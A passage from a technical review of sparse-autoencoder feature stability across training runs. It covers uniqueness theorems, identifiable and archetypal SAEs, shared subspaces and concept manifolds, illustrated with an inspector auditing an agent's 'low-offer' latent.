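For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this is 0.035. The guarantee then holds only for $k$ below 14.7, even for the best possible arrangement of directions. The inspector's SAE has $k = 32$, and researchers often run SAEs of this size at $k = 64$.

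The limit is far lower for real dictionaries. Among 16,384 random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.21, which lowers the limit to $k = 2$. A single pair with a cosine of one third or more lowers it to $k = 1$, and complete absorption produces a pair with a cosine of 0.71.

But the coherence condition is sufficient, not necessary. For the same random dictionary, it guarantees unique codes only up to $k = 2$, whereas the spark of 769 guarantees them up to $k = 384$. Coherence depends only on the two dictionary vectors with the largest absolute cosine similarity, so an SAE that fails the test may still have unique codes.

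Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give a looser condition, $\mu(k-1) < 1$, which would reach $k = 29$ here. It isn't strong enough in general. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have $\mu = 0.5$ and satisfy it at $k = 2$, but the sum of any two is the negative of the third, so that activation has two codes. (If latents can't be negative, as in most SAEs, only one of them is allowed. The classical conditions ignore this and are stricter than such SAEs need.)

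The restricted isometry property (RIP) measures how close a dictionary comes to dependence, and looks at whole sets of latents, not just pairs. For every code $z$ with at most $s$ active latents, it requires

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

If $\delta_{2k}$, the smallest constant that works for sets of $2k$ latents, is below 1, then $k$-sparse codes are unique and stable. Two such codes that each reconstruct the same activation to within $\epsilon$ can differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$, which is $4\epsilon$ when $\delta_{2k} = 0.75$. An inspector would want a guarantee close to this one, but checking the condition directly at $k = 64$ would mean testing more than $10^{323}$ sets of 128 latents, and no efficient alternative is known.

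### Whether the activations determine the dictionary

Now suppose nobody knows the dictionary. If only one latent is active at a time, the activations lie on $m$ lines, and another dictionary with $m$ directions needs one direction along each line. With two active latents, the activations that use latents 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those that use latents 1 and 3 fill another. The other dictionary has to cover the same planes with pairs of its own directions. The two planes cross along the direction of latent 1, so the other dictionary must also have a direction along that line.

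Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved this for any $k$. They construct a set of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes with the following property. If a dictionary whose spark is above $2k$ turns these codes into activations, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces them exactly with $k$-sparse codes must be the same one, reordered and rescaled. The large number comes from a counting argument. The set contains $k\binom{m}{k}$ samples for each combination of $k$ latents, while a rival dictionary has only $\binom{m}{k}$ combinations to offer. At least $k$ samples from the same original combination must therefore share a combination in the rival, which is enough to show that both combinations span the same space.

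Song and colleagues adapt this theorem to SAEs. Their version requires the spark condition of both dictionaries, although Hillar and Sommer need it only for the one that generated the data. The number of samples is enormous either way:

| | 80 latents, $k = 8$ | 16,384 latents, $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for all dictionaries | $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{133}$ |
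| Hillar and Sommer, random codes for a given dictionary | $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{67}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, allowing for noise | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{71}$ |
| Samples that Song and colleagues trained on | 50,000 | 500 million |

The smaller size is from one of Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data, and the larger from their SAEs on Pythia 160M.

These numbers are also sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data don't need to contain every combination of latents. If 16,384 latents are arranged in a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns, with $k = 128$, the data need only 256 combinations, one for each row and one for each column, because each latent is the only one in both its row and its column. The proof still requires a huge number of samples of each combination, but in simulations with small dictionaries, the probability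 of success approached one with a small fraction of the required total.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for a dictionary larger than the true one. In the grid arrangement, each surplus latent removes the guarantee for at most one true latent, as long as the dictionary is less than twice the true size. If the dictionary is smaller than the true one, it can't reproduce the data accurately enough for the theorem to apply. An inspector doesn't know the true size, if there is one, and so can't tell which case applies.

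The theorem requires exact sparsity, zero reconstruction error and the spark condition, and Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages all three. TopK does make the codes exactly $k$-sparse, but the reconstruction error stays well above zero. Even the most accurate TopK SAE in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left about a tenth of the variance unexplained.

For the spark condition, Song and colleagues rely on what they call the round-trip property, meaning that decoding a sparse code and then encoding the result should return the same code. An SAE that did this for every $k$-sparse code would satisfy the spark condition, because any two such codes that decode to the same activation would have to be equal. But training runs the encoder only on activations that the network produced, so the loss doesn't test it on the many combinations of features that never occur.

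So the theorem can't certify a real SAE. It doesn't predict disagreement either, and Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries did agree fairly well.

### The limits of a one-step encoder

A standard SAE encoder also has trouble finding the right code when only one exists. It scores each latent separately, without accounting for which others TopK will select.

Suppose again that the dictionary has 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 64 latents active at a value of 1 each, and that every encoder row equals the matching decoder direction. An active latent scores 1 plus interference from the other 63, while an inactive latent scores only interference. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036, and 64 of these with random signs add up to about 0.29. With more than 16,000 inactive latents, the highest of their scores will be around 1.1, so TopK will choose some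 of them ahead of active ones. The encoder therefore fails to recover the original code, even though the spark of 769 means that no other code with 64 latents or fewer produces the same activation. A trained encoder can do better than this on familiar activations, but it still scores every latent in one linear step.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs from different seeds on artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions, then matched their latents. They measured code overlap for each activation by dividing the number of latents active in both codes by the number active in either, so 1 means the codes use the same latents and 0 means they share none. In one design, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.935, but the code overlap was only 0.487. Keeping the dictionaries but replacing the encoders with orthogonal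 matching pursuit raised the overlap to 0.914. This slower method picks one direction at a time and refits after each choice.

The result was different on real activations from Pythia 160M. With the same design, the SAEs' own encoders had an overlap of 0.631, and matching pursuit had only 0.398. A better search for the sparsest code therefore doesn't necessarily make two runs agree on a real network.

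### Many optima, and data that no dictionary generated

Uniqueness theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data perfectly, but don't show that training will find one. The SAE loss is non-convex. Swapping the positions of the low-offer latent and an unrelated one doesn't change the loss, so if the loss were convex, the dictionary halfway between the two versions would be at least as good. But that dictionary contains two copies of the average of both directions and reconstructs worse.

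That pair of solutions is harmless because matching undoes the swap. A non-convex loss can also have local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change improves, even though a very different dictionary would have a lower loss. The seed can affect which local optimum a run ends in.

Dorrell shows that the L1 version of the problem can be rewritten as a convex problem if the dictionary is wide enough. For $N$ activations, $N(N+1)/2$ latents are sufficient. For a training set of 500 million tokens, that is about $1.25 \times 10^{17}$ latents, and even then part of the convex problem is NP-hard. Smaller dictionaries don't necessarily have bad local optima, but this result doesn't rule them out.

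The theorems also assume that a sparse dictionary generated the activations. Suppose instead that a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every time exactly, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a new dictionary that does equally well, but none of its directions has a cosine above 0.5 with any of the old ones. More data would not help choose between the two dictionaries.

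Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary don't need this assumption, but they don't determine a unique dictionary either. Sparse features that occur independently of each other satisfy the conditions whatever the angle between them. An inspector could therefore include polite low offers and rude generous ones in the training text, along with the more usual combinations, so that the SAE is more likely to keep the low-offer latent separate from rudeness.

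### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues tried to bring SAEs closer to what the theory requires. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data from the same source satisfy

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \epsilon_D$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders, $D$ and $D'$ the dictionaries, and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. This is a claim about agreement between runs. It doesn't mean that either run has found the network's true features, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim that the agreement extends to other kinds of data. The definition also sets no limit on the two tolerances, so everything depends on how small they are.

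The codes need their own condition because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still encode an input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has two pairs of directions in the same plane. For example, one pair could be "low offer" and "rude", at right angles, and the other "low offer, somewhat rude" and "rude, with a somewhat low offer". Either pair can exactly reconstruct an offer that is equally low and rude, so two SAEs that share all four directions could use different latents for it. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training usually produces them.

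Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the standard TopK design in two ways, and a variant called iSAE-ME adds a third:

- Latents can be negative, and the SAE keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size. This is called AbsTopK. Ordinary SAEs often spend two latents on opposite directions, which one signed latent can cover.
- A penalty discourages overlap between latents that compete on the same activation. It applies a form of RIP to the $2k$ latents with the largest scores and ignores combinations that don't come up.
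- In iSAE-ME, the encoder runs five times, and each pass can correct the scores using the latents chosen in the previous one.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs are nearly identifiable if they satisfy this approximate RIP, reconstruct accurately, and see varied enough data. For the data to be varied enough, each latent must be the only one shared by some pair of observed combinations, as in the grid example. Both tolerances shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied data was too weak and strengthened it.

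The accuracy requirement is severe. The error on every activation must be at most

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}$$

where $\delta$ is the approximate RIP constant, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length 1. If the directions are perfectly orthogonal ($\delta = 0$), codes have a length of about 1 too, and $\zeta$ can't be larger than that. At $k = 40$, the allowed error is then about 0.7% of the activation's length, and less in any realistic case. The lowest mean squared error they achieved on Pythia was 0.148, which is a typical error of 38%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their own SAEs on real networks.

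On artificial data, iSAE-ME worked very well anyway. With random directions, its code overlap was 0.997 and its average dictionary cosine was 0.999, compared with 0.113 and 0.606 for TopK. Part of this gap exists because the researchers generated data in which about half of the true coefficients were negative. A TopK SAE therefore needed two latents for every true direction and had enough for only half of the directions.

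Results on real activations are more mixed. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ on Pythia 160M and on DINOv2, a vision model:

| | Pythia: error | Pythia: dictionary cosine | Pythia: code overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: dictionary cosine | DINOv2: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
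| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On Pythia, most of the improvement comes from allowing negative values. An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token, and AbsTopK raises this to about 31. Adding the penalty lowered the overlap between runs on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2. The penalty did reduce its own measure of overlap between competing latents, which fell from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia, close to the 0.10 that 80 random directions would give.

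The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both models but the least similar dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is mainly optimization, since the more flexible encoder can represent the activations better. That is plausible, but the activations may also have many good sparse descriptions, and a more flexible encoder may be able to learn more of them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

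Signed latents have a drawback for an inspector who wants to switch one off. In an ordinary SAE, a latent at zero usually means that its feature is absent. An AbsTopK latent might be positive for low offers and negative for generous ones, so setting it to zero removes whichever is present. In a test of removing an unwanted association from a classifier by zeroing latents, TopK scored 0.381, iSAE 0.348 and iSAE-ME 0.293, where higher is better.

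The inspector can use the idea behind the penalty without changing the SAE. For each low offer in the transcripts, the inspector can take the 64 latents with the highest encoder scores, twice the SAE's $k$ of 32, and measure how much of the low-offer direction the other 63 can rebuild as a weighted sum. Random directions would account for about 8% of its squared length. If the figure is 95%, another encoder could drop the low-offer latent and still represent the same offers almost as accurately.

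## When the features change but the space they span does not

If a dictionary's other latents can reconstruct the low-offer direction, the next run may drop the latent for that direction and lose very little. This can also happen to a whole group of latents, so two dictionaries can have different directions throughout the group and still span the same part of activation space. An inspector who counts matching latents in the group would find none, even though neither run missed anything.

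### Three latents without a match

Suppose one run learns the three coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, and another run learns

$$b_1 = \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad b_2 = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right), \quad b_3 = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right)$$

Within each run, the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between an axis and one of the new directions is either −0.333 or 0.667, so no latent has a match at 0.7. But the two sets have the same span, meaning the set of points that weighted sums of the directions can reach. In both cases, that is the whole space.

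Both runs may have the same training loss. On the activation (3, 2, 1), the first run's latents have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the second run's have the values 1, 2 and 3, because $b_1 + 2b_2 + 3b_3 = (3, 2, 1)$. Both reconstructions are exact and use three latents. The L1 penalty is also the same, because the values add up to 6 in both runs.

Other activations break the tie. The second run would need a latent value of −1/3 to rebuild (1, 0, 0), and most SAEs don't allow negative values. On (1, 1, 0), the first run uses two latents and the second uses three. The ambiguity is greatest when the three properties usually occur together in similar amounts. If each property often occurs alone, sparsity favours the axes.

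*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a group of latents that fire together can keep some approximate freedom beyond reordering and rescaling. A linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity constraint, has far more freedom. Its best solutions all span the same subspace, and the training procedure determines which directions describe it.

The example needs three dimensions because, in a plane, even turning two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees leaves cosines of 0.707, just high enough to count as matches. When two sets of perpendicular directions span the same larger space, the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other can be as low as 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.125 in 64.

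To compare subspaces directly, one can choose perpendicular unit directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$ for one and $v_1, \dots, v_r$ for the other, and compute

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i,j} (u_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

This is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, and it doesn't depend on which directions are used to describe each subspace. In the example it is 1. Two random subspaces with $r$ of $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of $r/d$, which is 0.004 for three dimensions out of 768 but 0.65 for 500 out of 768. An overlap therefore means little without knowing the size of the subspaces.

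The idea that features can change while their span stays the same is older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that separately trained networks had low-dimensional subspaces in common but represented them with different directions. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found low similarity in most convolutional layers, even when comparing subspaces. Agreement is easier for SAEs trained on one network, because they all learn from the same activations.

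### The geometry of unstable features in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They first measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy, using the effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$th singular value of the set of decoder directions, divided by the sum of all singular values. A set spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions has an effective rank of $n$, and one concentrated in a few of them has a lower effective rank. Larger sets tend to span more dimensions, so the researchers compared samples of equal size.

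| Reappearance probability | Effective rank / 768 | Approximate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable features occupy 20 to 27% fewer dimensions than the stable ones. To see whether they occupy the same dimensions in every run, Gerasimov and colleagues took the $r$ main directions of the unstable set in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable set lay within their span. These directions captured almost as much of that set as the other run's own $r$ main directions did. A classifier that recognizes unstable features from their decoder directions also worked about as well on a new run as on the one it was fitted to.

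This is good evidence that unstable features are not random directions, but much weaker evidence that any particular one belongs to a small group like the three latents in the example. The unstable set has roughly 1,300 to 1,600 features, and its effective rank is almost two thirds of the available dimensions. Some of the agreement could also come from the activations, which vary more in some directions than in others and could pull every dictionary towards the same region. Comparing the borrowed subspace with the activations' main directions of variation would help separate these explanations.

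Gerasimov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They used 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of 8 of them. 80 of the directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features in nearly every run, but the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The subspace that the SAEs learned for those 20 was still more similar between runs than expected by chance.

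Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25, though. Four directions at right angles are enough to put every direction in a plane within 45 degrees of one of them. If the SAEs had learned 20 latents spread in all directions within the plane, almost every latent would have had a match at 0.7. Many of the learned latents must therefore have bunched together or left the plane, perhaps by mixing with some of the other 80 features.

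The researchers could still partly recover the lost features. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired and added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution. They then clustered the results, and the cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. However, they had to know how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder with the improved directions fixed did not improve the reconstruction.

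Gerasimov and colleagues present all this as evidence for one mechanism of instability and say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Two more direct tests

A stronger way to test whether a subspace belongs to the network is to remove it from the activations and retrain the SAE. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did this for dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the span of these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the span of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and the result held for both dictionary sizes they tried.

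An inspector could apply this test to low offers by removing the span of a group of low-offer latents from the activations, then checking whether low-offer latents reappear when the dictionary is retrained. If they do, the original group missed some of what the activations contain about low offers. However, dense latents are a favourable case for this test because they activate often, and a low-offer latent would rarely activate on ordinary text.

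The shared-subspace explanation did worse in a test on rare features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts protein structures and found four latents for zinc-binding sites and one for a histidine in a catalytic motif. Independent annotations or the known sequence motif supported all five labels, but none of the latents was stable across three seeds.

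For each of the five latents, Jedryszek and Crook collected from each run up to eight latents that fired on similar parts of the proteins, and compared the spans of these groups. The average overlap was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the controls, which were latents for single amino acids. The overlap for the five latents was no higher than for latents without a recognizable meaning.

The test covered only five latents and one way of forming groups. The SAEs also allowed 256 active latents on activations with only 384 dimensions, which is a weak sparsity constraint. Even the controls scored only 0.36 when grouped by firing pattern, compared with 0.85 when grouped by decoder direction, so grouping by firing pattern misses much of the real agreement. Still, the test found no shared subspace for the five latents, and it is the closest of these experiments to the inspector's problem because it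 starts from particular meaningful latents that failed to return.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a different reason why several dictionaries may be equally good. They suggest that many concepts lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold, rather than along a single direction. Days of the week, for example, form a circle, and temperatures form a line. In this view, an activation is the sum of one point from each currently relevant manifold.

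The work builds on *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and found circular representations of days, months and years in GPT-2.

A dictionary can represent a manifold in two main ways. It can use a small, fixed group of latents whose span contains the whole manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call "capture". Or it can tile the manifold with latents that each cover a small part, which they call "shattering" if the parts barely overlap and "dilution" if many redundant latents cover each part.

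The low-offer latent could be such a tile. One run might produce latents that respond most strongly to offers of 5%, 20% and 35%, and another might produce latents that respond most strongly to 12% and 28%. Both could reconstruct the agent's activations well, and neither set of boundaries would be more correct.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested TopK SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, of which four were active at a time. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when $k$ was also about 4. A smaller $k$ shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups of latents, and a larger $k$ diluted them.

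They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents. None captured the manifolds compactly. Adding latents to a group kept improving its reconstruction of a manifold well after the group had as many latents as the manifold has dimensions, which is what dilution predicts. To represent years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

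Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types and found that the decoder directions matched only weakly, but the arrangement of points on a given manifold matched closely. The close match is not very surprising because, as they point out, any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately has to preserve their geometry. Since the SAEs were of different types, the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from tiling.

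Some of these curves may not be continuous, either. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the circle of weekdays in the same Llama model. When the researchers moved an early activation around the circle at a constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day shifted the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. In natural text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

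Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which are discrete. If weekdays are seven separate states, a dictionary would naturally have one latent per day, and its boundaries would be less likely to move between runs. The size of an offer can vary continuously, so the tiling account may fit it better.

### Why do crowded features come back?

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions are the more stable ones, whereas both accounts would lead one to expect the most disagreement where latents are packed together. The pattern extends beyond Pythia to GPT-2, where crowding was again the best single predictor of stability, though its AUROC was only 0.698.

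One way to reconcile the results is that latents in crowded regions match easily. If every run fills the same small subspace with latents, each latent will have a neighbour within 46 degrees in the next run, whether or not the two represent the same feature. Lim and colleagues argued against this explanation because matched latents fire on the same tokens and the next-best candidates do not.

The stable features also seem to have the same boundaries in both runs. The median correlation is 0.90 with the matched latent and almost zero with the runner-up. If a feature in one run overlapped two features in the next, its activations would correlate moderately with both.

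But Lim and colleagues measured these correlations only for stable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation is about unstable ones. Perhaps stable features are the same in each run and many unstable ones are different mixtures within a shared subspace. The two teams' geometric measures are also compatible, because crowding depends on a latent's ten nearest neighbours and effective rank depends on the whole set. For example, five hundred perpendicular directions have an effective rank of only 500, but none of them has a close neighbour.

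Lim and colleagues' result counts against the simplest version of the subspace account, in which unstable features are packed into planes or other very small subspaces. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane have a mean cosine of about 0.53 with their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.14 for 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions. Features packed this tightly would be among the most crowded in the dictionary, but the unstable ones are mostly among the least crowded.

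Unstable features could in principle have counterparts in another run that fire on the same tokens but point in different directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have a decoder cosine of 0 and always fire together, or a cosine of 1 and never fire together. If many unstable features have such counterparts, the published match rates would underestimate how much the runs agree about when features are present.

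### Certifying a subspace instead of a feature

A subspace is useful to an inspector mainly because it can survive retraining when its individual latents do not. Suppose the first axis in the three-dimensional example is low offers, the second is rudeness and the third is pressure from a deadline. On the activation (3, 2, 1), switching off the first run's low-offer latent leaves (0, 2, 1). In the second run, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are equally close to that latent. Switching off $b_3$ leaves (1, 0, 2), so some of the low-offer signal remains, the rudeness signal is gone and the deadline signal has doubled. Two inspectors, one working on each run, could both report switching off the low-offer latent and yet have run different experiments. If they switch off all three latents instead, both get (0, 0, 0).

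A claim about the whole subspace is much vaguer than a claim about a single latent. If the agent stops refusing when the whole subspace is removed, its decision depends on low offers, rudeness, deadline pressure or some combination of these. The other side wants to know whether to offer 40%, and can't learn that from this result. A subspace also has no threshold, so it can't show that the agent's response changes at 40%, as the original latent seemed to.

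A larger subspace is easier to certify but less informative. In the extreme case, the subspace is the full 768-dimensional space, and every decision that depends on the activation depends on it. The inspector should therefore report the number of dimensions along with the overlap between runs, and compare that overlap with both $r/d$ and the result for control groups formed in the same way.

Latents that tile the same concept can be hard to group because they may point in quite different directions and, if the tiles don't overlap, never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately after accounting for all the others. It separated latents for colours, days and temperature much better than decoder cosines did, though this test used only three latents per concept. They warn that such groupings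 are still unreliable when latents respond to several things.

Suvorikova and colleagues' method compares groups of latents that have already been chosen. It distributes each latent's share of the total activity among the latents of the other dictionary, giving more to those that fire on the same inputs. If the low-offer latent had split into two, 70% of its share might go to one and 30% to the other, so the pair would account for all of it. The method also gives confidence intervals, but these cover only the choice of test documents, so they can't be used to predict what a third SAE would look like.

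Even when retrained dictionaries agree on a subspace, that doesn't show that the agent uses it. Li similarly found that a matching direction doesn't guarantee a matching effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that changing a subspace can alter the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. The model then behaves as if the feature had changed, although the subspace plays no part in its ordinary behaviour.

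A surprisingly large effect isn't reassuring either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied parts of a model's internal state from one movie review to another with the opposite sentiment. In a small Qwen model, copying one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have pushed the answer back by about twice the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to training methods that reward a larger effect. An SAE's loss doesn't depend on the model's output, so its subspaces don't have this bias. But an inspector reintroduces it by trying twenty groups of latents and reporting the one with the largest effect.

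If several runs agree on a small subspace, the inspector can make the claim specific again by training a linear probe for offer size inside it. In the three-dimensional example, with enough varied offers, the probe would find the low-offer axis from either run's latents, because both sets span the same space. The inspector could then report that direction along with the subspace, and the sceptical third party could check it without reproducing any latents.

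## Choosing a training method that makes runs agree

With a probe direction inside a shared subspace, the inspector and the third party can agree without having to match individual latents. The alternative is to train SAEs so that both get the same latents. Researchers have proposed about ten such methods, including Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE. They measured the gains on different networks and with different scores, so the published figures can't be used to rank the methods. It also matters whether the runs started out different and converged or were alike from the start.

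### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, argue that because of this freedom a small change in the seed or the data can produce a very different dictionary. They therefore confine each direction to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of real activations. There are far too many activations to average over directly, so they summarize them with cluster centres (32,000 in their main experiments) and learn

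$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is one latent's direction, and the rows of $C$ are the fixed cluster centres. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add to 1. The small correction $\Lambda$ lets a direction leave the hull by a limited distance.

On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the reported average cosine between matched latents was 0.927 for this method and 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3% and 89.5%.

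Brzozowski and Chung dispute the explanation. In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so each latent starts at the cluster centre with the same index. Every run uses the same centres, so the decoders are identical before training. The TopK SAEs in the comparison started from different random decoders, so the comparison changed both the hull constraint and the starting point.

Brzozowski and Chung also trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres but without the constraint, to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. In this table, the distance is 1 minus the average cosine between matched latents, so lower values mean more agreement. $R^2$ is the explained variance.

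| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: $R^2$ | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |

The full archetypal method, which adds the hull constraint to the shared start, produced less agreement between runs than the shared start alone and worse reconstruction, especially on Pythia.

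The table doesn't include an archetypal SAE with a random start. Brzozowski and Chung tested one separately on Pythia, drawing the weights and corrections at random for each run but keeping the cluster centres the same. The average distance from a latent to the nearest one in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17 over the same number of tokens, so the constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

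This second experiment is less conclusive than the first. If the random weights were spread over many of the 4,096 centres, every latent started near their average, an awkward starting point. With longer training or a better random start, the archetypal SAE might have caught up. Brzozowski and Chung also used only photographs of rabbits for DINOv2, studied only one layer of one language model, and didn't search for better settings.

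Brzozowski and Chung also object that a shared average component may have inflated the cosines. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. In the original paper, about 17% of the archetypal dictionary's total squared length lies along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard this as a sign of useful structure, and it could be, but a leftover average would also produce it.

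Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in both of their experiments, so their result about the shared start doesn't depend on the objection to the metric. The shared start was enough to produce the whole gain in their tests, so the original comparison is not good evidence that the hull constraint makes independent runs converge. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used archetypal SAEs in *Into the Rabbit Hull* because they considered them reproducible, but that was eight months before the reanalysis.

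Archetypal SAEs may still be useful for other reasons. In the original tests, the researchers checked whether single latents could detect the objects in four-object image collages. Archetypal SAEs averaged about 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs about 82%. The reanalysis did not cover this result. On text, however, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct activations competitively.

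An inspector could send the third party a file of cluster centres and would probably get back a dictionary with a matching low-offer latent. This would help both parties discuss the same latent, but much of the match would come from the file.

### Constraining a single run

Other methods leave the starting weights random and reduce the number of solutions that a run can reach. Wang and colleagues extend the Matryoshka SAE by treating every latent as its own level:

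$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p(\ell)\,\|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to that level. Training this way favours putting the most useful latents first. Wang and colleagues prove that, if a sparse dictionary with a high enough spark generated the data and its features differ in frequency, the best solution lists them from most to least frequent. Two runs that both reached this solution would therefore learn the same features in the same order.

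Matching ignores how latents are numbered, so a fixed order can't raise the match rate by itself. It could still help training find better solutions, and it did in a toy model with 100 known features, where the average cosine between runs was 0.664, compared with 0.572 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the ordered SAEs agreed less on average than Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed slightly worse. They agreed more only at the start of the list, and this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. A low-offer latent that rarely fires would probably come later than that.

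Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. They keep the decoder directions at length 1, so in practice the penalty acts on the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, it raised the share of live latents that passed the strict matching rule across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

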